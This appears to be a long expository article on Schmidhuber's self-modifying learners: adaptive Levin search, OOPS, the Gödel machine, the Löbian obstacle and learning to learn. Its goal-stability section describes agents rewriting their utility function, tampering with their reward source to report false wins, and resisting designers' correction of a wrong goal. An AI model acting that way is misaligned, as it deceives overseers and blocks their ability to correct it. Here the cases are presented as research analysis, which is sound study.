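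If the original learner pulled ahead, and its lead grew with experience, that would be good evidence of learning to learn. But its advantage might still come simply from varying how often it made changes. A further version could test this by making random changes at the rate the original learner used at the same point in its life. Any remaining advantage would have to come from which changes the original learner made, or from when it had them tested.

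Another worthwhile experiment would be to give an experienced learner a new task where its old solution is useless, such as a maze with the goal moved, and compare it with a new learner. The small reimplementation *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes* did this with a fixed learning method. Over ten runs, the learner reached the goal in 83% of late episodes when SSA filtered its changes and in 70% when it kept them all. A learner that started from scratch on each task succeeded every time. The mazes were tiny and easy to relearn, so these results are weak evidence about the original system, but they show that experience can leave a learner worse off than having none, even when SSA helps.

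## Applying the same test to a fixed learner: adaptive Levin search

In their 1997 paper, Schmidhuber and colleagues also applied the success-story algorithm to a learner that cannot change how it learns. This learner finds programs with Levin search, and after each success a fixed formula makes the instructions in the successful program more likely. The group ran it with and without the undoing rule. The learning method is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from that rule.

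### How Levin search divides its time

Leonid Levin published the method in 1973. To find a program that solves a given problem, it tries out candidates, some of which may never stop. Each candidate gets running time in proportion to its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its instructions.

The search proceeds in phases numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In phase $T$, it runs every program whose probability $D$ is at least $1/T$, and stops the program after

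$$\frac{D\,T}{c}$$

steps, where $c$ is a constant that the group set to 0.005. In phase 8, a program with probability 1/8 gets 200 steps and one with probability 1/2 gets 800. If none of them solves the problem, phase 16 admits programs with probability 1/16 for 200 steps each and doubles the limit for all the others. A program in an endless loop uses up its own allowance and no more.

Levin search reaches programs roughly in order of the number of steps they need divided by their probability. A program with probability 1/10 that needs 1,000 steps comes up at about the same point as one with probability 1/1,000 that needs 10 steps.

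### Optimal up to a constant

Suppose the best program for some class of problems takes $f(n)$ steps on a problem of size $n$. Levin search takes at most a constant multiple of $f(n)$, as long as it can check proposed solutions quickly. The best program is one of the candidates, and it gets a share of the running time roughly equal to its probability $D$, which does not depend on $n$. The search succeeds after about $f(n)/D$ steps, plus some extra for the earlier phases.

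The constant is thus about $1/D$, which Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, put at $2^l$ for a program that is $l$ bits long. For some problems, they think a general-purpose language is unlikely to express the fastest program in fewer than 50 bits. At 50 bits, the factor is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, and the search would take about 36 million years to find a program that runs for one second. They say this factor is why the method is rarely used in practice.

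A programmer can reduce the constant by adding powerful instructions for the problem, which makes useful programs shorter. Schaul and Schmidhuber did this for logic problems, using one solver that is fast but never stops if there is no solution, and a slower one that handles problems with or without a solution. They gave a third of the time to the slow solver, a third to the fast one's first random start, and a third to all its other starts. The combination takes at most about three times as long as the better of the two solvers. But it can run only these two, and they acknowledge that the trade-off is unavoidable, since a more general language always means a larger constant.

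### A large maze with a short solution

Levin search does best in the maze with 952 open fields, where Q-learning failed without full information. The maze is on a 39 by 38 grid, and the shortest route to the goal takes 127 steps. The agent has nine instructions. Eight make it walk forward until the way ahead is blocked or a field to one side is free, and then turn or keep its direction. The ninth jumps to another instruction in the program and has six settings for how often it jumps.

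Levin search found this program:

1. Walk until the field to the left is free.
2. Jump to instruction 1, three times.
3. Walk until the field to the left is free, then turn left.
4. Jump to instruction 1, five times.

The agent walks to the fifth opening on its left and turns into it, and it does this six times in all. The program consists of four choices among nine instructions, two choices of a jump target among four addresses, and two choices among six settings. Its probability is

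$$\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^4 \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 \approx 2.65 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in 3.8 million. The search took 97,395,311 steps, counting the moves and turns of every program it tried. At 127 steps or more for the solution, the general argument allows for about 480 million. The search was presumably cheaper because a collision with a wall ended a program, so most programs stopped well before their limit.

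The two Q-learners with limited inputs failed within a billion steps, and so did an agent that picked instructions at random. Lack of memory explains only part of this. One of the Q-learners received its five most recent instructions as input, so its table could represent the solution: turn left after four plain walks in a row and otherwise keep walking. But because Q-learning could not use the jump instruction, it had to string together about 30 suitable walks before earning its first reward, and a particular sequence of 30 instructions chosen at random from eight comes up once in about $10^{27}$ attempts. Levin search needed only four instructions because it could search for loops.

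This is a convincing demonstration for mazes with short solutions, and Schmidhuber and colleagues report similar results on many others of that kind. It provides little evidence about mazes without short solutions. Levin search also needed about 140 times as many steps as the Q-learner that could tell every field apart. The nine instructions cannot turn an agent around in a corridor, so they do not form a universal language, and the optimality result covers only the programs they can express. Finally, the agent goes back to the start before each new program, and Schmidhuber had called such repeatable trials artificial in 1994.

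### Learning from earlier solutions

Plain Levin search starts afresh on every problem. Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996) introduced an adaptive version in *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (EIRA is the earlier name of the success-story algorithm). This version resembles the system Schmidhuber had tried in September 1994.

The adaptive version keeps a table with the probability of each instruction at each address in a program, and similar tables for the jump settings. When a search succeeds, it applies one formula to every address the successful program used. The instruction at that address goes from probability $p$ to

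$$p + \gamma(1-p)$$

and the probabilities of all other instructions there are multiplied by $1-\gamma$. This is the same arithmetic as the self-modifying learner's IncP instruction, with $f = 1-\gamma$. The difference lies in who decides. The self-modifying learner draws the cell, the value and the amount from its own table, while here the programmer has settled all three.

With nine equally likely instructions and $\gamma = 0.2$, the probability of the successful instruction rises from 0.111 to 0.289 and that of each other instruction falls to 0.089. A successful program of four instructions without jumps becomes about 46 times as likely. A program that shares three of the four becomes about 14 times as likely, but one that shares none becomes only 41% as likely as before. Experience therefore speeds up the search for solutions that resemble earlier ones and slows the search for others.

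Nothing guarantees that the updates help with the next problem, so the group added the success-story algorithm. It runs after each search, just before the learner applies the formula. Each update forms its own batch, so the algorithm can judge successes one at a time. Search time counts as usual, so an update that slows the next search also lowers its own reward rate.

Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* later described the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, in which programs themselves shift the probabilities by reusing code from earlier solutions.

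### Seven goals

The second maze measures 23 by 23 fields and has seven goals, each further from the start than the one before. The learner first had to find goals 1 to 4 in each of ten rounds. The experiment then added goals 5, 6 and 7 one at a time, with ten rounds after each addition, for a total of 40 rounds. Reaching a goal brought a reward of 1 divided by the length of the route.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tried two regimes. In one, they reset all probabilities to equal values whenever a new goal joined the set, so the learner could use only what it learned within a set. In the other, it carried its table over. The first round with each set gave these results, in thousands of steps:

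| Method | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive, with resets | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| Adaptive, with resets and undoing | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| Adaptive, carried over | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Adaptive, carried over, with undoing | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

Most of the gain comes from the adaptive formula. On the full set of seven goals with resets, it cut the search from 27.8 million steps to 650,000, a factor of 43. Undoing cut it further to 405,000, a factor of 1.6. On the four easiest goals, adapting made the results slightly worse, because many programs reach them and plain search finds one quickly.

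Undoing helped in every column. The group reports a benefit of 13% to 26% in the carried-over regime, but 192 is 126% more than 85, so the 26% is probably missing its first digit.

Over all 40 rounds, carrying the table over saved steps only when the undoing rule let the learner discard some of its old experience. Without the rule, carrying the table over took a total of 1.82 million steps, slightly more than the 1.67 million with resets. With the rule, it took 873,000 steps, compared with 1.05 million with resets.

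The advantage was limited to finding new goals. By the last round with each set, the learner that carried its table over needed more steps than the one with resets, even with undoing. The group attributed this to "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions. A program inherited from an easier goal may take a longer route to the new one.

All these figures use the best learning rate for each method, chosen after the group tried every value of $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. The group also added a little random noise to the rate in the runs with undoing, where it helped slightly, but not in the others, where it hurt. A learner with a single life could not tune its rate this way. The more useful finding may be that, with undoing, the learner solved all the tasks within 100 million steps at every rate. Without undoing, the carried-over version worked well only at small rates and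 failed to find many of the goals at large ones.

### When forgetting a solution helps

The largest gains came when goal 6 joined the set, and the group traced them to two similar programs. The simplest solution for goal 5 is:

1. Walk until blocked, then turn left.
2. Jump to instruction 1, eleven times.
3. Walk until blocked, then turn right.
4. Walk until blocked, then turn right.

Replacing the last instruction with a jump to instruction 3, executed three times, gives the simplest solution for goal 6. But every success with the first program makes a jump at the fourth address less likely. The search for goal 6 therefore takes a long time, reward becomes rare, and the success-story algorithm starts to undo updates before the learner reaches the goal. This makes jumps more likely again and speeds up the search. Goal 5 also has a slightly longer solution that ends in a jump to instruction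 3, executed once. A learner that had found this solution would have had less to change.

This change was useful when the learner made it and harmful later, but that can't fully explain the damage. The two programs share their first three instructions, so starting from an untouched table, one success with goal 5 would make the program for goal 6 at least 14 times as likely at $\gamma = 0.2$. The damage probably comes from repeated successes, or from the other goals, whose solutions use the same table. When the algorithm undoes an update, it also removes the increases for the three shared instructions.

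At the end of the runs with resets, 61 changes to the table were still in force with undoing and 377 without it. In the carried-over regime, 63 remained with undoing and 996 without it. The group concluded that the algorithm kept about 16% and 6% of all changes, respectively. These percentages are approximate because the larger number in each pair comes from a separate run in which the learner may have found different programs.

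So few changes survive that it is hard to tell whether the algorithm identifies the bad ones or the learner simply benefits from forgetting. The reward rate falls whenever the task gets harder, because new goals take longer to find and bring less reward. The algorithm then undoes the most recent changes first, whether or not they caused the fall. Schmidhuber and colleagues describe the effect as a "safety net" that keeps the policy flexible. They could have tested whether forgetting alone was enough by using a learner that moves all its probabilities slightly back towards equality after each search. If that learner had done as well, measuring reward would have added little.

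Either way, the experiment is evidence for the undoing rule and not for self-modification, because the learner applied the same formula with the same $\gamma$ throughout, and no program it found could alter that formula. The group tested the self-modifying learner on other tasks, so the two were not compared directly.

### A reimplementation by coding agents

The learning method is also fixed in the small program *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes* (May 2026). The maze is a 5 by 5 grid with four pillars, which leaves 21 open fields. The agent starts in the centre and has to find a goal in one corner, and after every 200 episodes the goal moves to another corner. The agent senses which of the four neighbouring fields are blocked and can set one bit of memory.

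The learner uses REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely if good results followed them. After every five episodes it makes one update to a table of 192 numbers, and the success-story algorithm can undo that update later. These are the average success rates over ten runs, for the last fifth of the episodes with each goal:

| Goal | With undoing | Without undoing | Starting from scratch |
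|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Over ten runs, undoing helped with two of the three later goals but gave slightly worse results on the other, the third goal. Yet the program's documentation highlights a single run in which the learner with undoing reached that goal in about 8 steps and the one without it never did.

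In that same run, the algorithm undid 150 of about 160 updates, so the learner kept very little of what it had learned. Since starting from scratch worked every time, much of the benefit of undoing here may again come from forgetting. In the 1997 maze, starting from scratch was by far the slowest option because the solutions shared parts. Here the four goals lie in opposite directions, and the agent can easily learn each route in 200 episodes. The experiment therefore shows that undoing can limit the harm from old habits, but it does not test whether experience makes new problems easier.

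The program also changes the rule by waiting at least 200 steps before testing each update, so the stack does not empty every time the goal moves. Its documentation describes this as equivalent to the long runs of 1997, but the original learner had no fixed waiting time and ran its tests when a search ended.

The documentation lists this waiting time as one of six departures from the original. The other five are that the changes being judged are REINFORCE updates, a simple table of actions replaces programs, the maze is much smaller, every step carries a penalty of 0.04, and the goals do not get harder. The documentation also describes adaptive Levin search as part of incremental self-improvement, although the 1997 paper presents them as two separate learners.

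Coding agents wrote the program under Yad Konrad's direction. *How we built 58 numpy stubs in 40 hours* (Konrad, 2026) describes how one session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, managed 58 others, each of which reimplemented one experiment from Schmidhuber's papers. Konrad credits the idea to Yaroslav Bulatov, who leads the Sutro Group, a research collective that works on energy-efficient deep learning (South Park Commons, *Yaroslav Bulatov*). The collection's main purpose was to provide simple baselines for measuring how much data different algorithms move within a computer, not to test Schmidhuber's claims.

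Human checking was light. According to cybertronai's *Session Report* (2026), a few minutes after work on this batch of programs began, Konrad told the managing session to carry on without him. Other agents reviewed each of the 12 batches, and Konrad's project merged them all within about 90 seconds at the end. The agents originally signed 74 of the contributions, but the project later reassigned those to Konrad's name.

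cybertronai's *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026), the project's catalogue, answers "yes" to whether the program reproduces the 1997 paper. That is generous. The project's own rules asked for each paper's actual algorithm, "not a backprop shortcut", and this program contains neither Levin search nor a self-modifying policy. It does reproduce the smaller finding that a fixed learner can do better on a changing task if the success-story algorithm removes some of its updates.

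## From measured reward to proof: the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver and the Gödel machine

Adaptive Levin search adjusted its probabilities after each success, and these adjustments could slow the search for the next solution, even when the success-story algorithm (SSA) undid some of them. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), Schmidhuber called the adjustments rather arbitrary and proposed a search that does not use them. A year later he designed the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful.

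### Keeping old solutions

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) works through a series of tasks, searching each time for a single program that solves all the tasks so far. It then freezes that program, so later programs can read it but not alter it. A new program can call a frozen one as a subroutine, or copy it, edit the copy and run the edited version.

OOPS runs each program while still writing it. When execution reaches the end of the code written so far, OOPS tries the possible next instructions in turn. Some instructions change the probabilities of those that may follow, for example by making every instruction in a frozen program more likely. If the unfinished program causes an error or runs out of time, OOPS goes back to the last point with an untried option. It also undoes every change the abandoned instructions made, including changes to the probabilities, so a program can change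 the probabilities only for its own continuation.

For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program. It tests these only on the new task, because the frozen part solves all the earlier tasks before it requests another instruction. OOPS spends the other half on programs written from scratch, which must solve every task so far. If the most recent successful program also solves all future tasks, OOPS wastes at most half of its remaining time looking for alternatives.

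### Bias-optimality

A search starts with a bias, in the form of a probability for each candidate program. It is bias-optimal if it spends no more time on any candidate than that probability warrants. More precisely, a search is $n$-bias-optimal if, within any total time $T$, it is guaranteed to solve every problem that has a solution $p$ with a running time $t(p)$ of at most

$$t(p) \le \frac{P(p)\,T}{n}$$

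The ideal value of $n$ is 1, and OOPS achieves 8, ignoring some overhead that depends on the computer. It can lose a factor of 2 in each of three ways: by dividing its time between extensions and fresh programs, by starting with a short time limit and repeatedly doubling it, and by restoring memory after each test. Suppose a solution has a probability of one in a million and runs for 1,000 steps. An ideal search would find it within a billion steps, and OOPS within 8 billion.

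This guarantee limits the harm that experience can do. Unlike an update in adaptive Levin search, freezing a program does not lower the probability of any program that could already run without it.

But a bias-optimal search can still be hopelessly slow. Schmidhuber estimated that an ideal computer with the mass of the sun might solve a problem in a minute if the solution required 200 new bits of program and ran for $10^{20}$ steps. Similar problems requiring 300 new bits would remain out of reach for centuries. He also expected useful code to become harder to find as the collection of frozen programs grew, and hoped that some of these programs would help search the others.

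### The Towers of Hanoi

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or about 1.07 billion for 30 disks. The usual program is recursive. It calls itself to move all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and then calls itself again to move the others on top of it.

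Schmidhuber first trained OOPS to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos, a simpler task that also has a recursive solution. In both phases, OOPS had to solve the cases from $n = 1$ to $n = 30$ in order. It had 73 instructions, five of them specific to these tasks, and ran on an ordinary personal computer.

| Total time steps | Progress |
|---|---|
| 480,000 | Solves the first case of ones and twos |
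| 3 billion | Solves five cases, after extending the same program four times |
| 30.7 billion (0.3 days) | Finds a new program of five instructions that works for every $n$ |
| 260 billion (over a day) | Solves Hanoi with one and two disks |
| 541 billion (about 3 days) | Finds a new program of ten instructions that works for any number of disks |
| 679 billion (about 4 days) | Has solved Hanoi with up to 30 disks |

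The program that solved the first five cases of ones and twos was long and clumsy, and starting afresh took less computation than extending it again. While working on the sixth case, OOPS found a new program, which defines a procedure that writes a 1, calls itself for $n-1$, and then writes a 2. The new program solved the remaining 24 cases in about 20 milliseconds.

The Hanoi program starts with three instructions that make every instruction in the ones-and-twos program more likely. The chance of drawing these three is 0.003, but they make the remaining seven, which define the Hanoi procedure, about 700,000 times as likely. The whole program has a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$, compared with $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ for the last seven instructions without the first three. Experience therefore made a solution about 2,000 times as likely. Without it, OOPS might have needed more than eight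 years for the three-disk task instead of a day and a half.

This is clearer evidence of learning from experience than the self-modifying learners of the 1990s provided. OOPS tries programs systematically, so Schmidhuber could calculate roughly how much the earlier solution helped without a separate control run. But the experiment shows only one such transfer between different kinds of program, since he reported that the general ones-and-twos program did not benefit from the solutions before it.

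Schmidhuber also helped OOPS considerably by choosing a training task that teaches recursion and raising the probabilities of a few instructions before each phase. The programming language helped too. The five-instruction program has no test for zero and no subtraction, yet its procedure stops at zero and calls itself with a smaller number, so the instruction that defines procedures must supply both operations.

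OOPS also needs to be able to check whether a program has solved a task and to reset the task before trying another program, which a learner with a single life cannot do. Such a learner could measure how much reward a behaviour brings over the rest of its life only by following that behaviour until its life ends. Schmidhuber proposed that the learner instead prove the result in advance where it can.

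### A machine that reasons about its own code

The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) applied the idea to a program that can prove theorems about itself. Its initial software consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the computing time. The problem solver deals with the environment and could be any ordinary learning algorithm.

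Like the 1994 learner, the machine has one life. It aims to maximise a utility function $u$, a formal measure of how well things will go from now on. A typical choice is the expected total reward from the current time $t$ to the end of its life at time $T$:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $E$ is the expected value. The programmer describes the machine's situation in a set of axioms, the statements its proofs may start from.

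| Axioms about | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step of computation changes the machine's memory |
| Rewards and costs | How much each input is worth and each operation costs |
| Environment | What the programmer knows about how inputs depend on the machine's actions |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of symbols |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at the start, including the machine's own program |
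| Utility | The goal |

A program can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

The proof searcher tries out small programs called proof techniques. They can change a proof only through a few special instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems, so an invalid step can never enter a proof. Another instruction reads part of the memory and records its contents as a theorem, for example that cells 6 to 9 contained 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine's proofs can then use what it has observed. The instruction does nothing if reading the memory might change its contents.

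### When the machine may change itself

A proof technique can also write a program that would rewrite some or all of the machine's software. The machine runs this program only after proving a target theorem about a moment $t_1$ slightly in the future:

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1)$$

The moment lies in the future because the machine needs time to check the theorem and make the switch. If it doesn't switch, it keeps running its current software, which continues to search for other rewrites.

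Suppose the machine earns 1 reward per step and has 1,000 steps left. One possible rewrite would double its reward but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 2,000. If the machine keeps its current code, it will find a better rewrite after 100 steps, one that earns 5 per step. Waiting is therefore worth $100 \times 1 + 900 \times 5 = 4{,}600$, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. If the first rewrite left the proof searcher in place, the machine could still find the better one after 100 steps. Switching would then be worth $100 \times 2 + 900 \times 5 = 4{,}700$, and the theorem would be true. SSA could keep the first rewrite in either case, because the reward rate rises immediately. The Gödel machine does not have to calculate the totals, as long as it can prove which is larger.

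Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this point. Whenever the machine switches to a rewrite, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The comparison includes later self-modifications that the rewrite makes possible, so the machine needs no separate levels for improving itself and for improving how it improves itself.

The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already contains almost everything the optimality theorem claims. Proving a target theorem is the hard part, and it may require the machine to predict what its own search would find later.

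In the theorem, "globally optimal" also means only that switching is better than continuing the search, not that the new program is the best possible. A much better program might exist that the machine's searcher would never find.

Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction, but they also have to be true. Consistent axioms can describe a faulty memory chip as a working one, and the machine might then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber suggests a version for unreliable hardware in which theorems hold only with a certain probability, but the machine would still need correct probabilities.

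### Proof compared with measured reward

Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine's method theoretically much more powerful than SSA, which only measures whether earlier changes were useful. The proofs address several of SSA's weaknesses. SSA can mistake a change in the environment for the effect of a self-modification. The Gödel machine compares two futures that start at the same moment, so a change in the environment affects both. The machine can also accept a temporary loss if it proves that a larger gain will follow.

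In the 1990s systems, the learner's instructions could not alter SSA, whereas a rewrite in the Gödel machine may replace the proof searcher, the axioms and even the target theorem. It can't change only a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs. But the machine must approve any such rewrite using the existing versions of these parts, so it can't adopt a weaker test merely to make rewrites easier to approve.

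In exchange, the machine needs far more knowledge than SSA does. It can learn from a rise in reward only if its axioms connect past reward with expected future reward. Its programmer may choose very broad axioms, such as that the environment follows some unknown computable probability distribution. Broad axioms are more likely to be true, but they make it harder for the machine to prove that one action is better than another.

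The two approaches can work together. Schmidhuber suggests that SSA and other earlier methods could provide the machine's initial problem solver. The learner would then improve by trial and error until the proof searcher found something better.

### Unprovable improvements and slow searches

By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some rewrites may therefore be useful even though no proof can show it. Schmidhuber replies that humans could not do much in such cases either, but people often adopt a method that works well in tests without being able to prove that it will keep working. He could answer that a Gödel machine can also learn from tests, but that is true only if it has suitable axioms about probability.

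He has a better reply to an objection based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a given function. The machine needs only proofs about particular rewrites over a limited life, not a procedure for all programs, and some of those proofs may be easy.

For example, suppose the initial problem solver starts with an enormously long preparation phase, and the environment gives the maximum reward for pressing a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing. The machine may also delete its proof searcher, ending its own self-improvement, because further searching would only take time away from pressing the lever.

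Most useful proofs are probably much harder to find. The initial searcher applies Levin search to proof techniques, so its search time has the same large constant factor, roughly one divided by the probability of the best technique. If the language has 73 equally likely instructions, as in the Hanoi experiment, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of about one in $2 \times 10^{37}$. Even if the technique needed only a single step, a computer performing a billion steps per second could take $6 \times 10^{20}$ years to reach it.

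After its first success, the machine can reuse earlier proof techniques through OOPS. It can also rewrite its proof searcher to make it faster, but it must first use the existing, slower searcher to find the proof for that rewrite. Schmidhuber suggests adding generally useful theorems to the axioms so the machine does not have to derive them, but leaves the choice of theorems as an open practical question. A better theorem prover would also shorten the search, though it could not supply true axioms about an unfamiliar environment.

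### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A rewrite that speeds up the proof searcher also raises a problem of principle. A faster searcher finds good rewrites sooner. To count this benefit in a proof, the machine has to show that the rewrites its searcher will approve are good, so it has to show that the theorems it proves are true.

Schmidhuber discusses the limits found by Gödel and Rice, but not a related theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let $\Box\varphi$ stand for "$T$ can prove the statement $\varphi$". Löb's theorem is:

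$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

The formula in brackets expresses trust that if $T$ can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. According to Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this formula only for statements $\varphi$ that it can already prove.

This follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom gives a larger system that can prove that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. But $T$ proves $\varphi$ exactly when adding "not $\varphi$" leads to a contradiction, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result it must be inconsistent, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

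Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying programs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that takes an action only after proving that it serves the agent's goal, and that may build a successor. The agent can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it might try to argue that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use $T$, this argument requires $T$ to prove that whatever $T$ proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. LessWrong's short explainer *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to form trust the Löbian obstacle.

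The agent can still trust a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose system 1 consists of system 0 plus the assumption that everything system 0 proves is true, and each later system adds the same assumption about the one before it. An agent that starts with system 100 can approve a successor with system 99, which can approve one with system 98. But each generation can prove less than its parent, and after 100 generations none of the added assumptions remain. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline but considered them only partial solutions.

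The obstacle doesn't block every change to a Gödel machine. Some rewrites improve only the problem solver and leave the searcher alone, so the machine may be able to prove that they help without trusting its later proofs. A machine with a limited life will also encounter only proofs up to a certain length. For any such limit, $T$ can in principle establish that every proof within the limit has a true conclusion by checking all possible proofs, though checking them one at a time would take far longer than the machine's life. The obstacle matters most for major changes to the proof searcher, and the freedom to make such changes set the Gödel machine apart from SSA.

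In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, a reader asks how much the obstacle matters if researchers accept a fixed top level and let everything below it become very powerful. SSA is such a top level. It does not have to prove anything about itself, and the learner cannot improve it.

### Whether a machine would keep its goal

A Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is useful according to the current one. For this reason, Schmidhuber rejects the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus function that promises huge rewards. Steve Omohundro argued more generally in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it.

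Everitt, Filan and colleagues found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that this depends on how the system evaluates its future. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose good play earns an average of 0.5 per move, careless play earns 0.1, and each move counts for 10% less than the one before. Over an unlimited future, good play is worth 5 and careless play is worth 1, while a constant utility of 1 is worth 10. After the replacement, every move looks equally good to the agent, so we can assume it plays carelessly.

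| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, taking into account that it will play differently | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function, and the ignorant agent may do so by accident because it is indifferent to the change. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent begins with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do.

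The Gödel machine resembles the realistic agent because its target theorem uses the present utility function and accounts for how a rewrite will change later behaviour. But the machine usually starts with a policy that is far from optimal, so the result does not cover it directly, and the security of its goal depends on how sound its axioms and proofs are.

A stable goal can be a problem. If the designers specify the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also stop exploring, since exploring usually means giving up some reward. Everitt and colleagues add that their theorem does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the game program so that it reports wins that never happened. This changes the agent's input but not its utility function. A Gödel machine that maximises the sum of its reward inputs has the same weakness, since it might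 prove that tampering with their source is useful.

### Attempts to build one

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) moved the design closer to working software. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with MIRI, a research institute where Yudkowsky worked, Steunebrink said that building an actual machine was "currently ongoing work". He said programmers had once used self-modifying code to save expensive memory, but had mostly given it up because it led to so many errors. Lenat had the same trouble when Eurisko rewrote its own control loop. Steunebrink hoped that automated reasoning had matured enough for a machine to work out when and how to change its code safely.

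No full implementation of the Gödel machine appears to exist as of October 2026. The recent paper *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, borrows the name for coding agents that edit their own code, but its design relies on estimates of which changes are promising instead of proofs.

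## What machine learning took up, what it left, and who claims credit

Schmidhuber and colleagues published their 1997 paper in an issue of *Machine Learning* edited by Lorien Pratt and Sebastian Thrun. Both belonged to a circle of researchers interested in "learning to learn", the subject of a 1995 NIPS conference workshop. Pratt and Thrun also edited the book *Learning to Learn*, which includes a chapter by Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph. Most other members of the circle used the phrase for something much less ambitious than a program that rewrites its own learning method.

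### Learning to learn as transfer

Rich Caruana, for instance, studied multitask learning, in which one neural network learns several related tasks at once. In one example, he used an ordinary fixed learning algorithm to train a network to predict both which pneumonia patients were in most danger and what their later laboratory results would be. Doctors would not have those results when a patient arrived, so the network could not use them as inputs. But learning to predict them gave it internal features that also helped it predict which patients were in danger.

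Jonathan Baxter worked out how much such sharing can save. Suppose that all tasks share a representation with $b$ adjustable numbers, and that each task also needs $a$ numbers of its own. If a learner studies $n$ tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each task grows roughly in proportion to

$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

With $a = 10$ and $b = 10{,}000$, this comes to 10,010 for a single task and 110 per task for a hundred.

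In the introduction to their book, Thrun and Pratt say that a program learns to learn if its performance on each task improves both with experience of that task and with the number of tasks. The learning algorithm need not change, so even adaptive Levin search could qualify. A researcher can easily test for this by comparing a learner trained on many tasks with one trained on a single task. For the self-modifying learner and its five functions, the Lugano group's only comparison was with an estimate of how long random search would have taken.

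In 2020, Schmidhuber complained that people sometimes confuse meta-learning with simple transfer, which even a standard network can achieve by training on one set of images before another. For him, "true" meta-learning requires a learning algorithm written in a universal programming language, instructions that can change that algorithm in any computable way, and a framework that keeps only useful changes. This is stricter than the 1997 definition, which required only that a learner compare learning methods and keep the better ones.

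### Gradient descent as the outer loop

The approach that became popular had a separate origin. In 1990 Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell showed that a neural network can learn while its weights stay fixed, because its changing internal activity can store what it has learned. The weights then act as the learning algorithm, and researchers can find good ones by gradient descent.

Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Conwell did this in 2001 with an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had introduced in 1997. They gave the network points from an unknown quadratic function of two variables. It had to predict the value at each point, and it received the correct value one step later. Gradient descent adjusted the weights over many such functions to make the predictions more accurate. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new functions, which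 it learned using only its memory cells.

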